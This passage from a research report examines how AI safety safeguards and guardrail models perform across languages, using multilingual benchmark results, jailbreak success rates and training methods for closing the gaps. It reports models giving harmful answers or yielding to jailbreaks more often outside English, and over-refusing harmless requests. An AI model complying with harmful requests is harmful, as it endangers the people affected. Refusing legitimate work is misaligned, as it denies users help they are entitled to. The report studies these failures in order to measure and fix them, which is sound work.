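Management is probably the largest hidden cost. The African project needed about four weeks of annotation, written guides with worked examples, a chat channel for each language and checks on every batch. Vij and colleagues list 46 contributors for ten languages. If each spent one 40-hour week on the project, that would be 184 hours per language, about four times as long as one person needs to score the answers. Some contributors may have done the scoring, so the two figures may overlap. A project can also run out of time before it runs out of money.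 The African benchmark has no prompts that mix Xhosa with English because the team had no time to check them, although the annotator's fee would have been only $137.

There is less evidence on security. To keep its data secure, the Canadian team used Microsoft's Bing Translator inside Excel. The output kept slipping into Mandarin, so a native speaker had to do "massive" post-editing. A different tool might have produced better Cantonese, but nobody compared them. Akinode and colleagues, by contrast, sent their harmful prompts to freelancers and published the dataset. A company's unpublished prompts about weapons would need much more care, but most of a general safety test is less sensitive.

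Suppose these hidden costs bring the total for Bengali to $50,000. If only 1% of its 230 million native speakers used a developer's model, the evaluation would cost just over two cents per user, not counting the cost of fixing any problems it found. This fixed cost explains a developer's decision not to run the evaluation only if the developer has very few Bengali users or puts almost no value on knowing whether its model is safe for them.

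## How safeguards perform when only the language changes

Researchers measure a safety gap by giving the same model the same requests in English and in another language. They need harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A good test gives separate rates for harmful answers, refusals, deflections and over-refusal in each language.

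Mistranslated prompts and uneven scoring make it hard to change only the language. In some of the tests below, the scoring errors are about as large as the gap between languages.

Early studies found that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, gave harmful answers much more readily in languages with little available text than in English. Results for newer models vary more.

### Two open models in ten languages

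The government AI institutes whose joint test provided some of the cost estimates above also measured how safe the models' answers were. According to *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Annotators rated an answer acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm, whether or not the model refused.

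On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. In every language, the share of acceptable answers was within about 10 to 15% of the English result, staying above 80% for the better model and above 60% for the other.

| Language | Compared with English | Judge and annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
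| Japanese | jailbreaks succeeded 63.7% and 33% of the time, against 26.3% and 23% | 18.9% |
| Telugu | inconsistent; no overall rate given | 15.0% |
| Mandarin Chinese | weaker; 65% and 67% of answers to jailbreaks acceptable | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 21 of 496 answers unacceptable where the English one was acceptable | 8.9% |
| French | about 1 point apart overall | 8.3% |
| Korean | 98 jailbreaks succeeded only in Korean, 29 only in English | 6.7% |
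| Swahili | about 50% of answers to jailbreaks acceptable for at least one model | 5% or less |
| Malay | weaker; no overall rate given | 5% or less |
| Cantonese | no significant difference | 5% or less |

Jailbreaks made up 251 of the 699 prompts in the full set and were the weakest category in every language. Averages can hide this weakness. In French, both models did 8 to 10 points worse than in English on jailbreaks but 6 to 8 points better on requests for private information, so the overall difference was tiny. The Cantonese and Farsi teams translated no jailbreaks, so their good results are not comparable with the Japanese or Korean ones. On privacy, the best of the other languages beat English by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

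The models often replied in the wrong language. One answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts and half of the Cantonese ones in English. The model's English refusal training may make its English answers safer, in which case the Telugu results partly measure its safety in English. The Telugu annotator also marked many answers harmless because they had nothing to do with the prompt, so the test counted these deflections in the model's favour.

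The LLM judge was least reliable in Telugu, which has little text, and Japanese, which has plenty. In the Japanese team's tallies for 800 answers, there were 159 cases where the annotators saw a refusal that the judge had missed, perhaps because polite refusals in Japanese tend to be indirect. These cases do not affect the safety score. In another 59, the judge accepted an answer that the annotators found unacceptable, and it never made the opposite mistake. The judge rated 10.3% of one model's answers and 2.8% of the other's as unacceptable, whereas the annotators' figures were 20.3% and 7.5%. The judge therefore missed at least half of the unacceptable answers. For the first model, the judge's error of 10 percentage points is about as large as the gap between languages that the exercise was meant to measure.

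Several languages had only one human annotator, and the Japanese team notes that annotators could see which model had written an answer and how the judge had scored it. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The institutes ran the test only once in most languages. Both models are also old. They date from 2024, and the institutes tested them in the months before February 2025.

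### Southeast and South Asian languages

For SEA-SafeguardBench, Tasawong and colleagues gave 11 models 600 general prompts, 349 of them harmful, in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. The commercial models' results hardly changed with the language. GPT-4.1 gave safe answers 98.9% of the time in English and 98.4% in the other languages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 97.4% and 97.2% of the time. Among the open models, Llama 3.1 fell from 90.9% to 83.6%, while Gemma 3 rose from 94.8% to 95.2%. Gemma 2, one of the two models in the government test, fell by 4 points in its smaller version.

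These small differences probably understate the gap. Tasawong and colleagues used a guardrail model, Llama Guard 3, to decide which answers were safe, and they also tested how well it did this. Their scores imply that it caught about 73% of harmful answers in English but only 44% in Burmese, with the same rate of false alarms. A model that gave equally harmful answers in both languages would therefore have looked safer in Burmese.

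Native speakers also wrote prompts on local subjects, such as festivals and public figures, in both English and their own language. The drops were larger for these prompts, from 86.7% to 81.8% for GPT-4.1 and from 83.2% to 70.9% for Llama 3.1, though Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 85.0% to 88.9%. The team used one model to score the English answers and another for the rest, so some of the difference may come from the scorers.

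Gemini 2.0 Flash's results also show why refusals should be reported separately. On the general prompts, it refused more often in the Southeast Asian languages, answering without refusing 51.3% of the time compared with 60.5% in English, but its rate of safe answers did not improve.

In South Asia, *IndicSafe* tested ten models in 12 languages and found that a model's answers to a prompt received the same label in all 12 only 12.8% of the time. Agreement across 12 languages is a demanding standard, so this low figure doesn't show that safety training hardly carries over. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time (0.84^12 ≈ 0.12). The judge chose among four labels and agreed only moderately with human annotators, so its errors alone could give 16% of answers a different label. The 12.8% figure is good evidence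 that results vary with language, but it is a poor measure of how much more dangerous one language is than another.

### Seven African languages

TukaBench covers much newer models. Akinode and colleagues sorted answers into harmful, refused and deflected, so readers can see what replaces a refusal when the language changes. The table gives results for requests with no added attack, averaged over three sets of prompts. The figures for African languages are also averaged over six languages.

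| Model | Harmful, English → African | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% → 9.3% | 90.7% → 83.1% | 3.5% → 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% → 32.6% | 81.0% → 43.4% | 5.0% → 24.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.4% → 10.8% | 83.2% → 63.4% | 7.3% → 25.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% → 7.5% | 80.7% → 79.9% | 8.4% → 12.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% → 2.4% | 76.0% → 53.6% | 21.9% → 44.0% |
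| Grok 4 | 23.1% → 9.0% | 72.1% → 78.7% | 4.8% → 12.3% |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8% → 17.2% | 78.1% → 62.7% | 6.1% → 20.1% |

Harmful answers more than double for Claude Haiku 4.5, barely change for Gemini 3.1 Pro and fall by more than half for Grok 4, though the Grok 4 results are incomplete. On average, harmful answers rise by only 1.4 points. Refusals fall by an average of 15.4 points, and deflections replace nearly all of the lost refusals. The gap is therefore large when measured by refusals but almost absent when measured by harmful answers.

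Deflections, answers that miss the point of a request, give nobody dangerous help, but this protection lasts only as long as the model understands the language poorly. On the prompts written for African settings, Grok 3 deflected 50% of the Amharic requests and gave harmful answers to 13%. Its successor, Grok 4.3, understood more of the requests and deflected only 27%, but it gave harmful answers to 18%.

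#### Translation and local content

The averages above reflect changes in more than the language, because only one of the three sets consists of plain translations. That set, 100 harmful requests from an existing English benchmark, comes closest to changing only the language. The next table uses only that set and covers the eight models with results in all seven African languages.

| Model | Harmful answers, English | Average of seven African languages | Worst language |
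|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 2.9% | 8% (Yoruba) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 4.4% | 10% (Xhosa) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 7.6% | 14% (Igbo) |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 8.0% | 16% (Yoruba) |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 15.0% | 22% (Amharic) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 18.3% | 29% (Chichewa) |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 19.3% | 30% (Yoruba) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 32.1% | 58% (Yoruba) |

The last column uses *worst-language scoring*, which rates a model by the language in which it does worst. Claude Haiku 4.5's average of 32% would mislead both a Yoruba speaker, who faces a rate of 58%, and an Amharic speaker, who faces 8%. In this table, the worst-language score ranks the models in the same order as the average does, but the rates are one and a half to three times as high. Each figure rests on 100 prompts, so the highest of seven will partly reflect bad luck. Chance could account for much of the difference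 between GPT-5.2's average of 2.9% and its worst-language score of 8%, but not for the difference between Claude Haiku 4.5's 32% and 58%.

Across the eight models, translation alone raises the rate of harmful answers from 3% to 13%. When Akinode and colleagues adapted the same requests to African settings, the rates were 15% in English and 19% in the African languages. For the requests that people in Nigeria wrote from scratch, the rates were 20% and 19%. The gap disappears because the rate in English rises so much.

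There are at least two explanations. The original benchmark has been public since 2024, and developers may have trained their models to refuse its prompts or very similar ones, which would make the models look safer in English than they are. When building the locally written set, the team also dropped any prompt that GPT-5.2 trivially refused, which would raise the English rates. Either way, a translated test can exaggerate the difference between languages and miss failures that affect both.

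#### What human readers found

All of these rates come from an LLM judge, GPT-4.1. To check it, native speakers of six languages labelled five models' answers to the same 50 prompts. By majority vote, they found 25.7% of GPT-5.2's answers and 20.0% of Grok 4's harmful, while the judge's figures for the full sets were 9.3% and 9.0%. The 50 prompts may have been harder than the rest, although Akinode and colleagues describe the sample as representative. But the judge agreed with the majority on only 65% of the answers, so Grok 4's apparent improvement from English to African languages may be a judging error. Newer judges did only slightly better, with Gemini 3.5 agreeing on about 70% and Claude Opus 5 on about 68%.

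The human labels also change the order of the languages. Amharic seems the safest of the six by harmful answers alone, at 21.6%, but it also had the fewest refusals, at 15.2%, because the models deflected 63.2% of the Amharic requests. Swahili had more harmful answers, at 29.2%, but the models refused 61.6% of the requests.

Refusals are a good sign only if the model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. On 100 harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, the judge found that GPT-5.2 refused 72% in English and an average of 59% in six African languages. If this is right, GPT-5.2 has the lowest rates of harmful answers in the second table partly because it refuses most requests on sensitive subjects, even harmless ones. These figures need confirmation because they are surprisingly high and the human check covered only harmful prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused fewer harmless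 requests in the African languages than in English, but it was no more useful, because its deflections rose from 12% to 39%.

Over-refusal can make a model look safer in a language than it is in other tests too. Mustafa and Wu describe results from the LinguaSafe benchmark in which Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but refused more harmless requests. Of the 27 safety benchmarks they reviewed, only five measured over-refusal systematically.

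### Guardrail models

Guardrail models classify text instead of answering it, so researchers score them differently. The usual measure is the *F1 score*, which combines two rates. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful texts that the guardrail flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set contains 100 harmful texts, and a guardrail flags 80 of them along with 20 harmless ones. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 80%. If it instead flags one harmful text and nothing else, its precision is 100%, but its recall is 1% and its F1 is about 2%.

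The most extreme results come from Singapore. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced RabakBench, a set of 1,341 texts in Singlish (an English-based creole), Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and tested 13 guardrails on it. According to Mustafa and Wu, WildGuard had an F1 of 78.89% on Singlish and 2.32% on Tamil. Roughly 1,030 of the texts are harmful, so an F1 of 2.32% means that WildGuard caught at most about 16 of them in Tamil. The F1 of Amazon's commercial service, Bedrock Guardrails, fell from 66.50% on Singlish to 0.06% on Chinese.

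Translation errors could explain a small part of this. Chua and colleagues reused their Singlish labels for the translations, so if a translation softened an insult, the guardrail would be marked wrong for letting it through. But language experts rated the Chinese translations nearly as good as human-checked ones, and no plausible number of errors would bring a working filter down to 0.06%. WildGuard's developers designed it for English, and the Bedrock result suggests that Amazon's filter did not work in Chinese at all when the team tested it.

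Performance drops much less for guardrails with some multilingual training. The next table gives F1 scores from SEA-SafeguardBench for three of them on the 600 general prompts.

| Language | Llama Guard 3 | PolyGuard | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.1% | 85.1% | 68.1% |
| Vietnamese | 81.2% | 83.2% | 56.8% |
| Indonesian | 80.8% | 83.5% | 56.4% |
| Thai | 79.5% | 80.9% | 51.1% |
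| Malay | 78.1% | 82.8% | 50.7% |
| Tagalog | 77.9% | 77.8% | 36.0% |
| Tamil | 78.2% | 79.6% | 21.4% |
| Burmese | 69.2% | 75.8% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's filter flagged nothing in Burmese, harmful or harmless. Its average over the eight languages is 42.6%, which would not reveal this to anyone.

F1 also hides over-refusal. In English, PolyGuard has a slightly higher F1 than Llama Guard 3, but it flagged 33% of harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 3 flagged only 12%. F1 does not count the harmless prompts a guardrail correctly lets through, so a filter that blocked everything would score about 74% on this set, higher than Llama Guard 3 scores in Burmese. On RabakBench it would score about 87%, higher than WildGuard scores on Singlish. The score for blocking everything rises with the share of harmful text, so F1 scores from tests with different shares are not comparable.

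Some simpler filters fail mainly by blocking too much. One kind flags any text to which a language model assigns a low probability, on the assumption that attacks look unusual. In a study that Mustafa and Wu cite, such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali questions, though they would have scored very well on a test with only harmful prompts.

Bodo, a language of north-east India with about 1.5 million speakers, seems to be an exception. In a shared task on detecting hate speech, the best system for Bodo reached an F1 of 0.85, ahead of the best one for English at 0.81, although Bodo had the least text of the four languages. The organisers attribute this partly to the data. Annotators agreed far more often about the Bodo posts (a kappa of 0.63, against 0.37 for English), and the posts were easier to classify. Each language had its own posts, so language was not the only thing that changed.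 The result shows that a well-made dataset can produce a high score in a language with very little text, but not that a chatbot would be safe in Bodo.

### The size of the gap and the size of the audience

The gap in harmful answers to translated requests is small for the best recent models in these tests, at about 2 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 and 7 for Claude Sonnet 5. It is 11 points for Llama 4 Maverick, 19 for DeepSeek 3.2 and 30 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Human readers would probably find higher rates of harmful answers in the African languages, so the small gaps are the least certain. Anthropic has since released newer versions of all three Claude models, which none of these tests covers.

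If the cost explanation is right and the safety work is effective, languages with more paying users should have smaller gaps. Averaged across the eight models in the second African table, the rate of harmful answers to the translated requests was 6% in Swahili, 10% in Amharic, 11% in Hausa, 13% in Xhosa, 16% in Chichewa and Igbo, and 22% in Yoruba. Swahili's low rate fits the prediction, since tens of millions of people across East Africa use it as a second language. Yoruba's rate does not fit, because it is much higher than Xhosa's even though Yoruba has several times as many native speakers. In SEA-SafeguardBench, OpenAI's filter likewise did far worse in Tamil than in Thai, which has fewer native speakers.

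Speaker numbers are a poor measure of a paying audience, but even among languages with wealthier speakers, safeguard performance does not closely track audience size. Japanese has over 100 million mostly well-off speakers, yet jailbreaks against one of the models in the government test succeeded more than twice as often in Japanese as in English. Bedrock Guardrails failed almost completely in Chinese and did best in Singlish, which has a few million speakers and much English vocabulary.

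Akinode and colleagues find a clearer pattern when they group the languages by how much text and how many tools each has. Harmful answers and deflections together are least common in Swahili and most common in the group with the fewest resources, which includes Yoruba. Amharic is an exception, with more deflections than its resources would predict, which the team suspects is due to its script. Differences in how well models read each language fit these results better than differences in how many customers speak it, but the two overlap, and seven languages are too few to separate them.

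Comparing the three Claude models gives stronger evidence against audience size as the main cause. The same company sells all three, so each has the same potential customers in Nigeria. Yet on the requests translated into Yoruba, Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 7%, Claude Sonnet 5 to 8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 58%. Haiku is the smallest and cheapest of the three, and the one people with little money are most likely to use.

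## Whether safety training in a language closes its gap

Training experiments can test the cost explanation's fourth prediction, that speakers of a small language get about the same protection as English speakers once someone pays to cover their language. If a model's safeguards are weak in Hausa only because nobody paid to translate the safety data, training on translated data should repair them. That training should help much less if the model saw so little Hausa in pretraining that it can barely process the examples.

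### An early experiment with translated data

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, ran this test on Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They started with the 7-billion-parameter base version, which had no safety training, and an English dataset of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They machine-translated the dataset into nine other languages and used it to train the model in two stages. The first was *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. The second was *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which it learns from the scores that a second model gives its answers. They also tested Meta's chat version, which Meta had trained for safety on data whose languages it did not disclose.

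The table gives harmful answers as a share of the answers that addressed the request.

| Training | Five high-resource languages | Five low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Fine-tuning on translated data | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then RLHF, on translated data | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Shen and colleagues found hardly any gap between high- and low-resource languages before safety training. Fine-tuning then lowered the rate of harmful responses by 20 points in high-resource languages such as Spanish and Chinese, but by only 10 in the low-resource group, which included Hausa, Igbo and Kamba. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language helped neither group. They conclude that pretraining is the bottleneck.

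The results fit that conclusion, but bad translation could also explain them. A small open model translated the data, and its errors were probably worst in the low-resource languages. The RLHF also seems to have gone wrong in general, since it left the model less safe than fine-tuning alone, even in high-resource languages. Meta's chat version is harder to explain away. Its training lowered the rate in the low-resource languages by 23 points, more than twice as much as training on translated data did. If Meta's data was mostly English, as seems likely, much of the effect of English safety training carried over to those languages.

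The rates in the table leave out irrelevant answers, and, as in the African tests, the gap also depends heavily on how one treats these deflections. Meta's chat version addressed 90.8% of requests in the high-resource languages and only 36.8% in the low-resource ones. Multiplying these figures by the rates in the table suggests that roughly 32% of all its answers were harmful in the high-resource languages and 21% in the low-resource ones.

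### Reward models that guess

The second model in RLHF is a *reward model*. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same request and record which one people preferred. The reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score R by minimising

loss = −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher. The language model then writes new answers, and training shifts it towards those that score well. A reward model's accuracy is the share of unfamiliar pairs it ranks correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

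*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models are 63% to 66% accurate in high-resource languages but only 49% to 50% accurate in low-resource ones. At 50%, a reward model scores harmful answers above refusals as often as below them, so it provides no useful signal for RLHF. This could explain why RLHF did so little for Hausa and Igbo. However, Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy figures come mainly from Shen and colleagues and need replication, so they are not separate evidence. Even 63% accuracy is poor, which again suggests that the problem went beyond low-resource languages.

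Lucas and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing 20 harmful-content classifiers on 50 dialects of English. Dialects share most of their pretraining text with standard American English and need no translation. Without further training, the classifiers were right 82.8% of the time in standard American English and 67.1% of the time on average in the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples cut the gap to 0.2 percentage points or less, at 97.4% accuracy. In six dialect communities, the rate of missed harmful texts remained about 6 points higher, which Lucas and colleagues take as support for the pretraining bottleneck. The main result seems to favour the cost explanation, since paying for examples removed nearly all of the gap where the models had already learned the language.

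### How far English refusals reach

Refusal in English seems to depend largely on a single direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a text. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested whether harmful prompts in four African languages move small open models in the same direction. They averaged the activations for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones, which gave the English refusal direction r(English). They then calculated the same difference in each other language L, and the share of the English direction that it retained:

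retained share = (r(English) · r(L)) / (r(English) · r(English)) × 100%

At 100%, harmful prompts in L push the model as far towards refusal as English ones do. A negative share means they push it away from refusal.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

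Llama's results in Swahili are the only clear case of transfer. A low share of refusals can result from poor command of the language or from refusal training that does not carry over to it. Oppong and colleagues found examples of both. Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so poor command of the language was evidently not the cause. Some Twi outputs, however, copied the prompt or drifted into Bible verses, and some Amharic answers broke down into corrupted script. Translated refusal data might fix failures like Mistral's, but probably not those caused by poor command of the language.

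The study is correlational and covers models with only 7 to 8 billion parameters. No developer had specifically trained these models for safety in African languages. The results therefore show how little safety training in English carried over, but they don't show what safety training in Swahili would achieve.

Larger commercial models fit the pretraining explanation less well. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million answers from 61 configurations of commercial models. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, and a statistical method from educational testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

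P(safe answer) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

Here θⱼ is the general safety of model j, and δⱼL is its extra strength or weakness in language L. The difficulty of prompt i has three parts: βᵢ in English, γL for the language as a whole, and τᵢL for that prompt in that language. The factor αᵢ measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model failed most often in English. These included all 16 configurations of Grok, which gave harmful answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Grok failed to understand only about 2% of the time, so deflection does not explain the difference. Many configurations are the same model at different settings, so the 22 represent far fewer separate models. But if the amount of pretraining text alone determined safety, English should not come last for any of them, so how a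 developer trains its model to refuse must matter too.

Bad translations of the test prompts explain only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few errors were serious, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car". Native speakers examined 30 prompts that had perfect translations but extreme values of τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these mentioned American institutions, for example, and others sounded less threatening in the new language. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gap has several connected causes.

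### Getting more out of the same data

Since 2025, researchers have found ways to use a model's English safety training as the teaching material for other languages. *MPO*, short for multilingual reward gap optimization, starts from a measure of how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

G = (average log-probability per token of the safe answer) − (the same for the unsafe answer)

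*MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 has a gap G of 1.58 in English but only 0.04 in Bengali and 0.05 in Swahili. Its method widens the gap in four steps.

1. Take 100 English requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and machine-translate them into six languages.
2. Calculate G in English with the original model and keep the result as a target.
3. Train the model to bring G in each other language towards that target, by minimising (βG(L) − G(English))², where β is a scaling factor.
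4. Penalise changes to the model's internal representation of the English prompts, so that its English abilities stay intact.

After this training, the average success rate of MultiJail attacks across English and five other languages fell from 31.9% to 6.0%. It fell from 49.5% to 12.4% in Bengali and from 37.8% to 10.8% in Swahili. Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant answers as successful attacks, so such answers cannot explain the drop.

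Other training methods did much worse with the same translated examples. DPO, a standard way of training on pairs of answers, barely changed the Swahili rate, and CPO raised it to 67.0%. Training on translated data can therefore make a model less safe, and a developer who tried only one method might wrongly conclude that safety training doesn't work in that language.

Self-distillation needs translated requests but no answers. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. For example, the student receives a harmful request in Bengali, while the teacher receives it in both Bengali and English, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training keeps the teacher fixed and moves the student's probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's. It gives more weight to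 tokens where the teacher is confident and the student's prediction differs, which tends to happen at the words that begin a refusal.

Qin and colleagues trained models in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in ten languages. The success rate of attacks on Llama 3 fell from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese, although neither language was in the training data. General knowledge scores hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning also made Llama 3 safer, but its score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48.2% to 17.7%.

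Lucas and colleagues name three findings that would refute their bottleneck claim. One is that RLHF across languages matches the 78% to 89% reduction in harm they credit to safety work during pretraining. Self-distillation is a different method from RLHF, but it cut successful attacks by 94% in Swahili and 87% in Javanese without new pretraining. This is strong evidence against a general claim that training after pretraining cannot work in low-resource languages.

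The same method succeeded for Swahili with another model but mostly failed with Qwen3, apparently because Qwen3 knew too little Swahili. Its rate of unsafe or invalid Swahili answers fell only from 94.9% to 63.8%, made up of 57.1% invalid answers and 6.7% unsafe ones. Qwen3 reasoned safely in English but often could not write a usable reply in Swahili.

A third approach changes the model's weights directly. Lemofouet and colleagues describe *sparse weight editing*, which locates the small set of weights most responsible for safe behaviour in a high-resource language. It then calculates a transformation that moves the model's representations of harmful prompts in low-resource languages to match those of harmful prompts in high-resource ones. A formula gives this transformation in one step, with no further training. In tests on eight languages, the method reduced successful attacks with little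 effect on reasoning.

In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) describe related research of their own, in which adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters improved safety in ten languages. Such methods could make coverage very cheap, but not all of them are reliable. When Qin and colleagues tried PolyRefuse, another method that works on internal representations, the average success rate of attacks on Llama 3 rose slightly, from 21.2% to 22.4%.

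### Local guardrail models, or translation into English

A guardrail model has to recognise harm but not write a reply, so it needs less command of the language. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues covers three guardrails trained on local material. One, SEALGuard, was trained on 266,000 prompts in nine languages, some translated and some locally sourced, and blocked 48% more attacks than LlamaGuard. The prompts came from the researchers' own benchmark, which may have favoured their model. For another, CultureGuard, the developers used language models to adapt examples to each culture, then filtered the examples and had native speakers validate them. The guardrail outperformed ones trained on translated English data.

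LionGuard 2, built for Singapore, beat commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks. Its developers found that adding naively translated training data made the system perform worse. Selecting translations carefully can reduce this problem. In a Hindi project that the review also describes, 40,000 translated examples that passed a quality filter worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

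The cheaper alternative is to translate each message into English and classify the translation. In one comparison in the review, this approach beat multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. The developer no longer needs a dataset for each language but pays to translate every message. At the roughly 0.4 cents per item that Al Sahili and colleagues projected for translating test prompts, $10,000 would cover about 2.3 million messages. Translation therefore makes the most financial sense for languages with little traffic, while languages with heavy traffic can justify their own guardrails.

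Lucas and colleagues object that translation adds delay, loses the cultural context needed to judge harm and gives attackers another system to exploit. Lost context is the most serious objection for insults and coded local terms. It matters less for a request for bomb-making instructions, which is recognisable even in a poor translation. But a language with too little traffic to justify its own guardrail is also likely to have the worst machine translation.

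### Safety at the expense of usefulness

Training that prevents harmful answers can also make harmless ones worse. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this in large open models. They compared each model with a version whose refusal direction had been removed, giving both the same harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, such as how to kill a process on a computer. *Safety Cost* is the rate at which an LLM judge prefers the answer from the version without refusals:

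Cost(L) = P(unaligned answer preferred to aligned answer, in language L)

The table shows how many percentage points each language's Safety Cost lies above or below that of English.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +16.1 | +5.6 | −6.0 | −1.8 |
| Vietnamese | +20.1 | +11.6 | +1.8 | −10.4 |
| Arabic | +19.3 | +12.9 | +4.6 | −13.3 |
| Korean | +20.1 | +12.2 | +3.8 | −13.6 |
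| Thai | +21.1 | +12.5 | −1.2 | −12.4 |
| Average | +19.3 | +10.9 | +0.6 | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that speakers of other languages consistently bear a greater burden, but this holds clearly for only two of the four models. They attribute Qwen3's negative figures to safeguards that don't activate outside English. Their safety results only weakly support this explanation, since Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of harmful prompts in both English and Thai, and to 7.0% in Arabic.

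The difference in Gemma 3 is large, and a visible cause is how often it refuses harmless requests. On the hardest set of these, it refused 22% in English, 41% in Thai and 53% in Vietnamese. Answer length explains some of its higher Safety Cost, but an average difference of 13.3 points remained when Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length. On ordinary requests with no sensitive content, the difference was 6.2 points. Gemma 3 was at least as safe in Thai as in English, with 3.5% unsafe answers against 5.4%, so a test that used only harmful prompts would have shown no disadvantage for Thai speakers.

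### What money for translation could close

The MPO results allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap a small translation budget can close. The table compares attack success rates on MultiJail with the English rate for the same model, before and after training on 100 machine-translated examples per language.

| Model and language | Gap before | Gap after | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Bengali | 34.9 points | 10.2 points | 71% |
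| Llama 3.1, Swahili | 23.2 points | 8.6 points | 63% |
| Gemma 2, Swahili | 12.1 points | 7.3 points | 39% |
| Gemma 2, Bengali | 17.8 points | 15.9 points | 11% |

Even at $5 to correct each example, the data for one language would cost $500. The fourth prediction is therefore partly right, because a small amount of money can make a model much safer in a language it already handles. But equal spending did not produce equal safety, and the share of the gap that closed varied widely with the model. The models tested were also small and open, and neither Bengali nor Swahili is among the languages with the least text.

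Where a model cannot write a sensible answer, as with Qwen3 in Swahili, it needs training on more text in the language before refusal training can help much. Adding text is also a fixed cost. It costs far more than translating a few hundred prompts, but it improves everything the model does in the language. However, Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a safe model on a new language can weaken its safeguards even when the data is harmless, so a developer that adds Twi text would have to repeat the safety training and testing.

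Native authorship matters most for harms that an English dataset does not contain. Banerjee and colleagues found that, in tests across 11 cultures, models that looked safe on standard toxicity measures still gave answers that local annotators judged insensitive or harmful. Fine-tuning on those annotators' preferences substantially reduced such answers.

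## How companies and public bodies choose which languages to protect

Social media companies had to choose which languages to protect years before AI developers did. They use *classifiers*, programs that flag posts likely to break the rules, and *moderators*, who read posts and decide what to remove. A classifier is mostly a fixed cost, because a company has to gather examples in Amharic, then train and test the program, however many people post in the language. Moderators are closer to a marginal cost, since twice as many posts need about twice as many moderators.

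### Facebook and Ethiopia in 2021

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, leaked internal company documents. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) attributes failures in India and Myanmar to a shortage of moderators who spoke local languages, and reports that Facebook had known for years how deep its problems went. Ethiopia became one of the best-known cases because a civil war had begun there in November 2020. According to a Vice News report quoted by Media Matters, an internal audit in 2020 found that Facebook had no automated detection of hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, the country's two largest languages.

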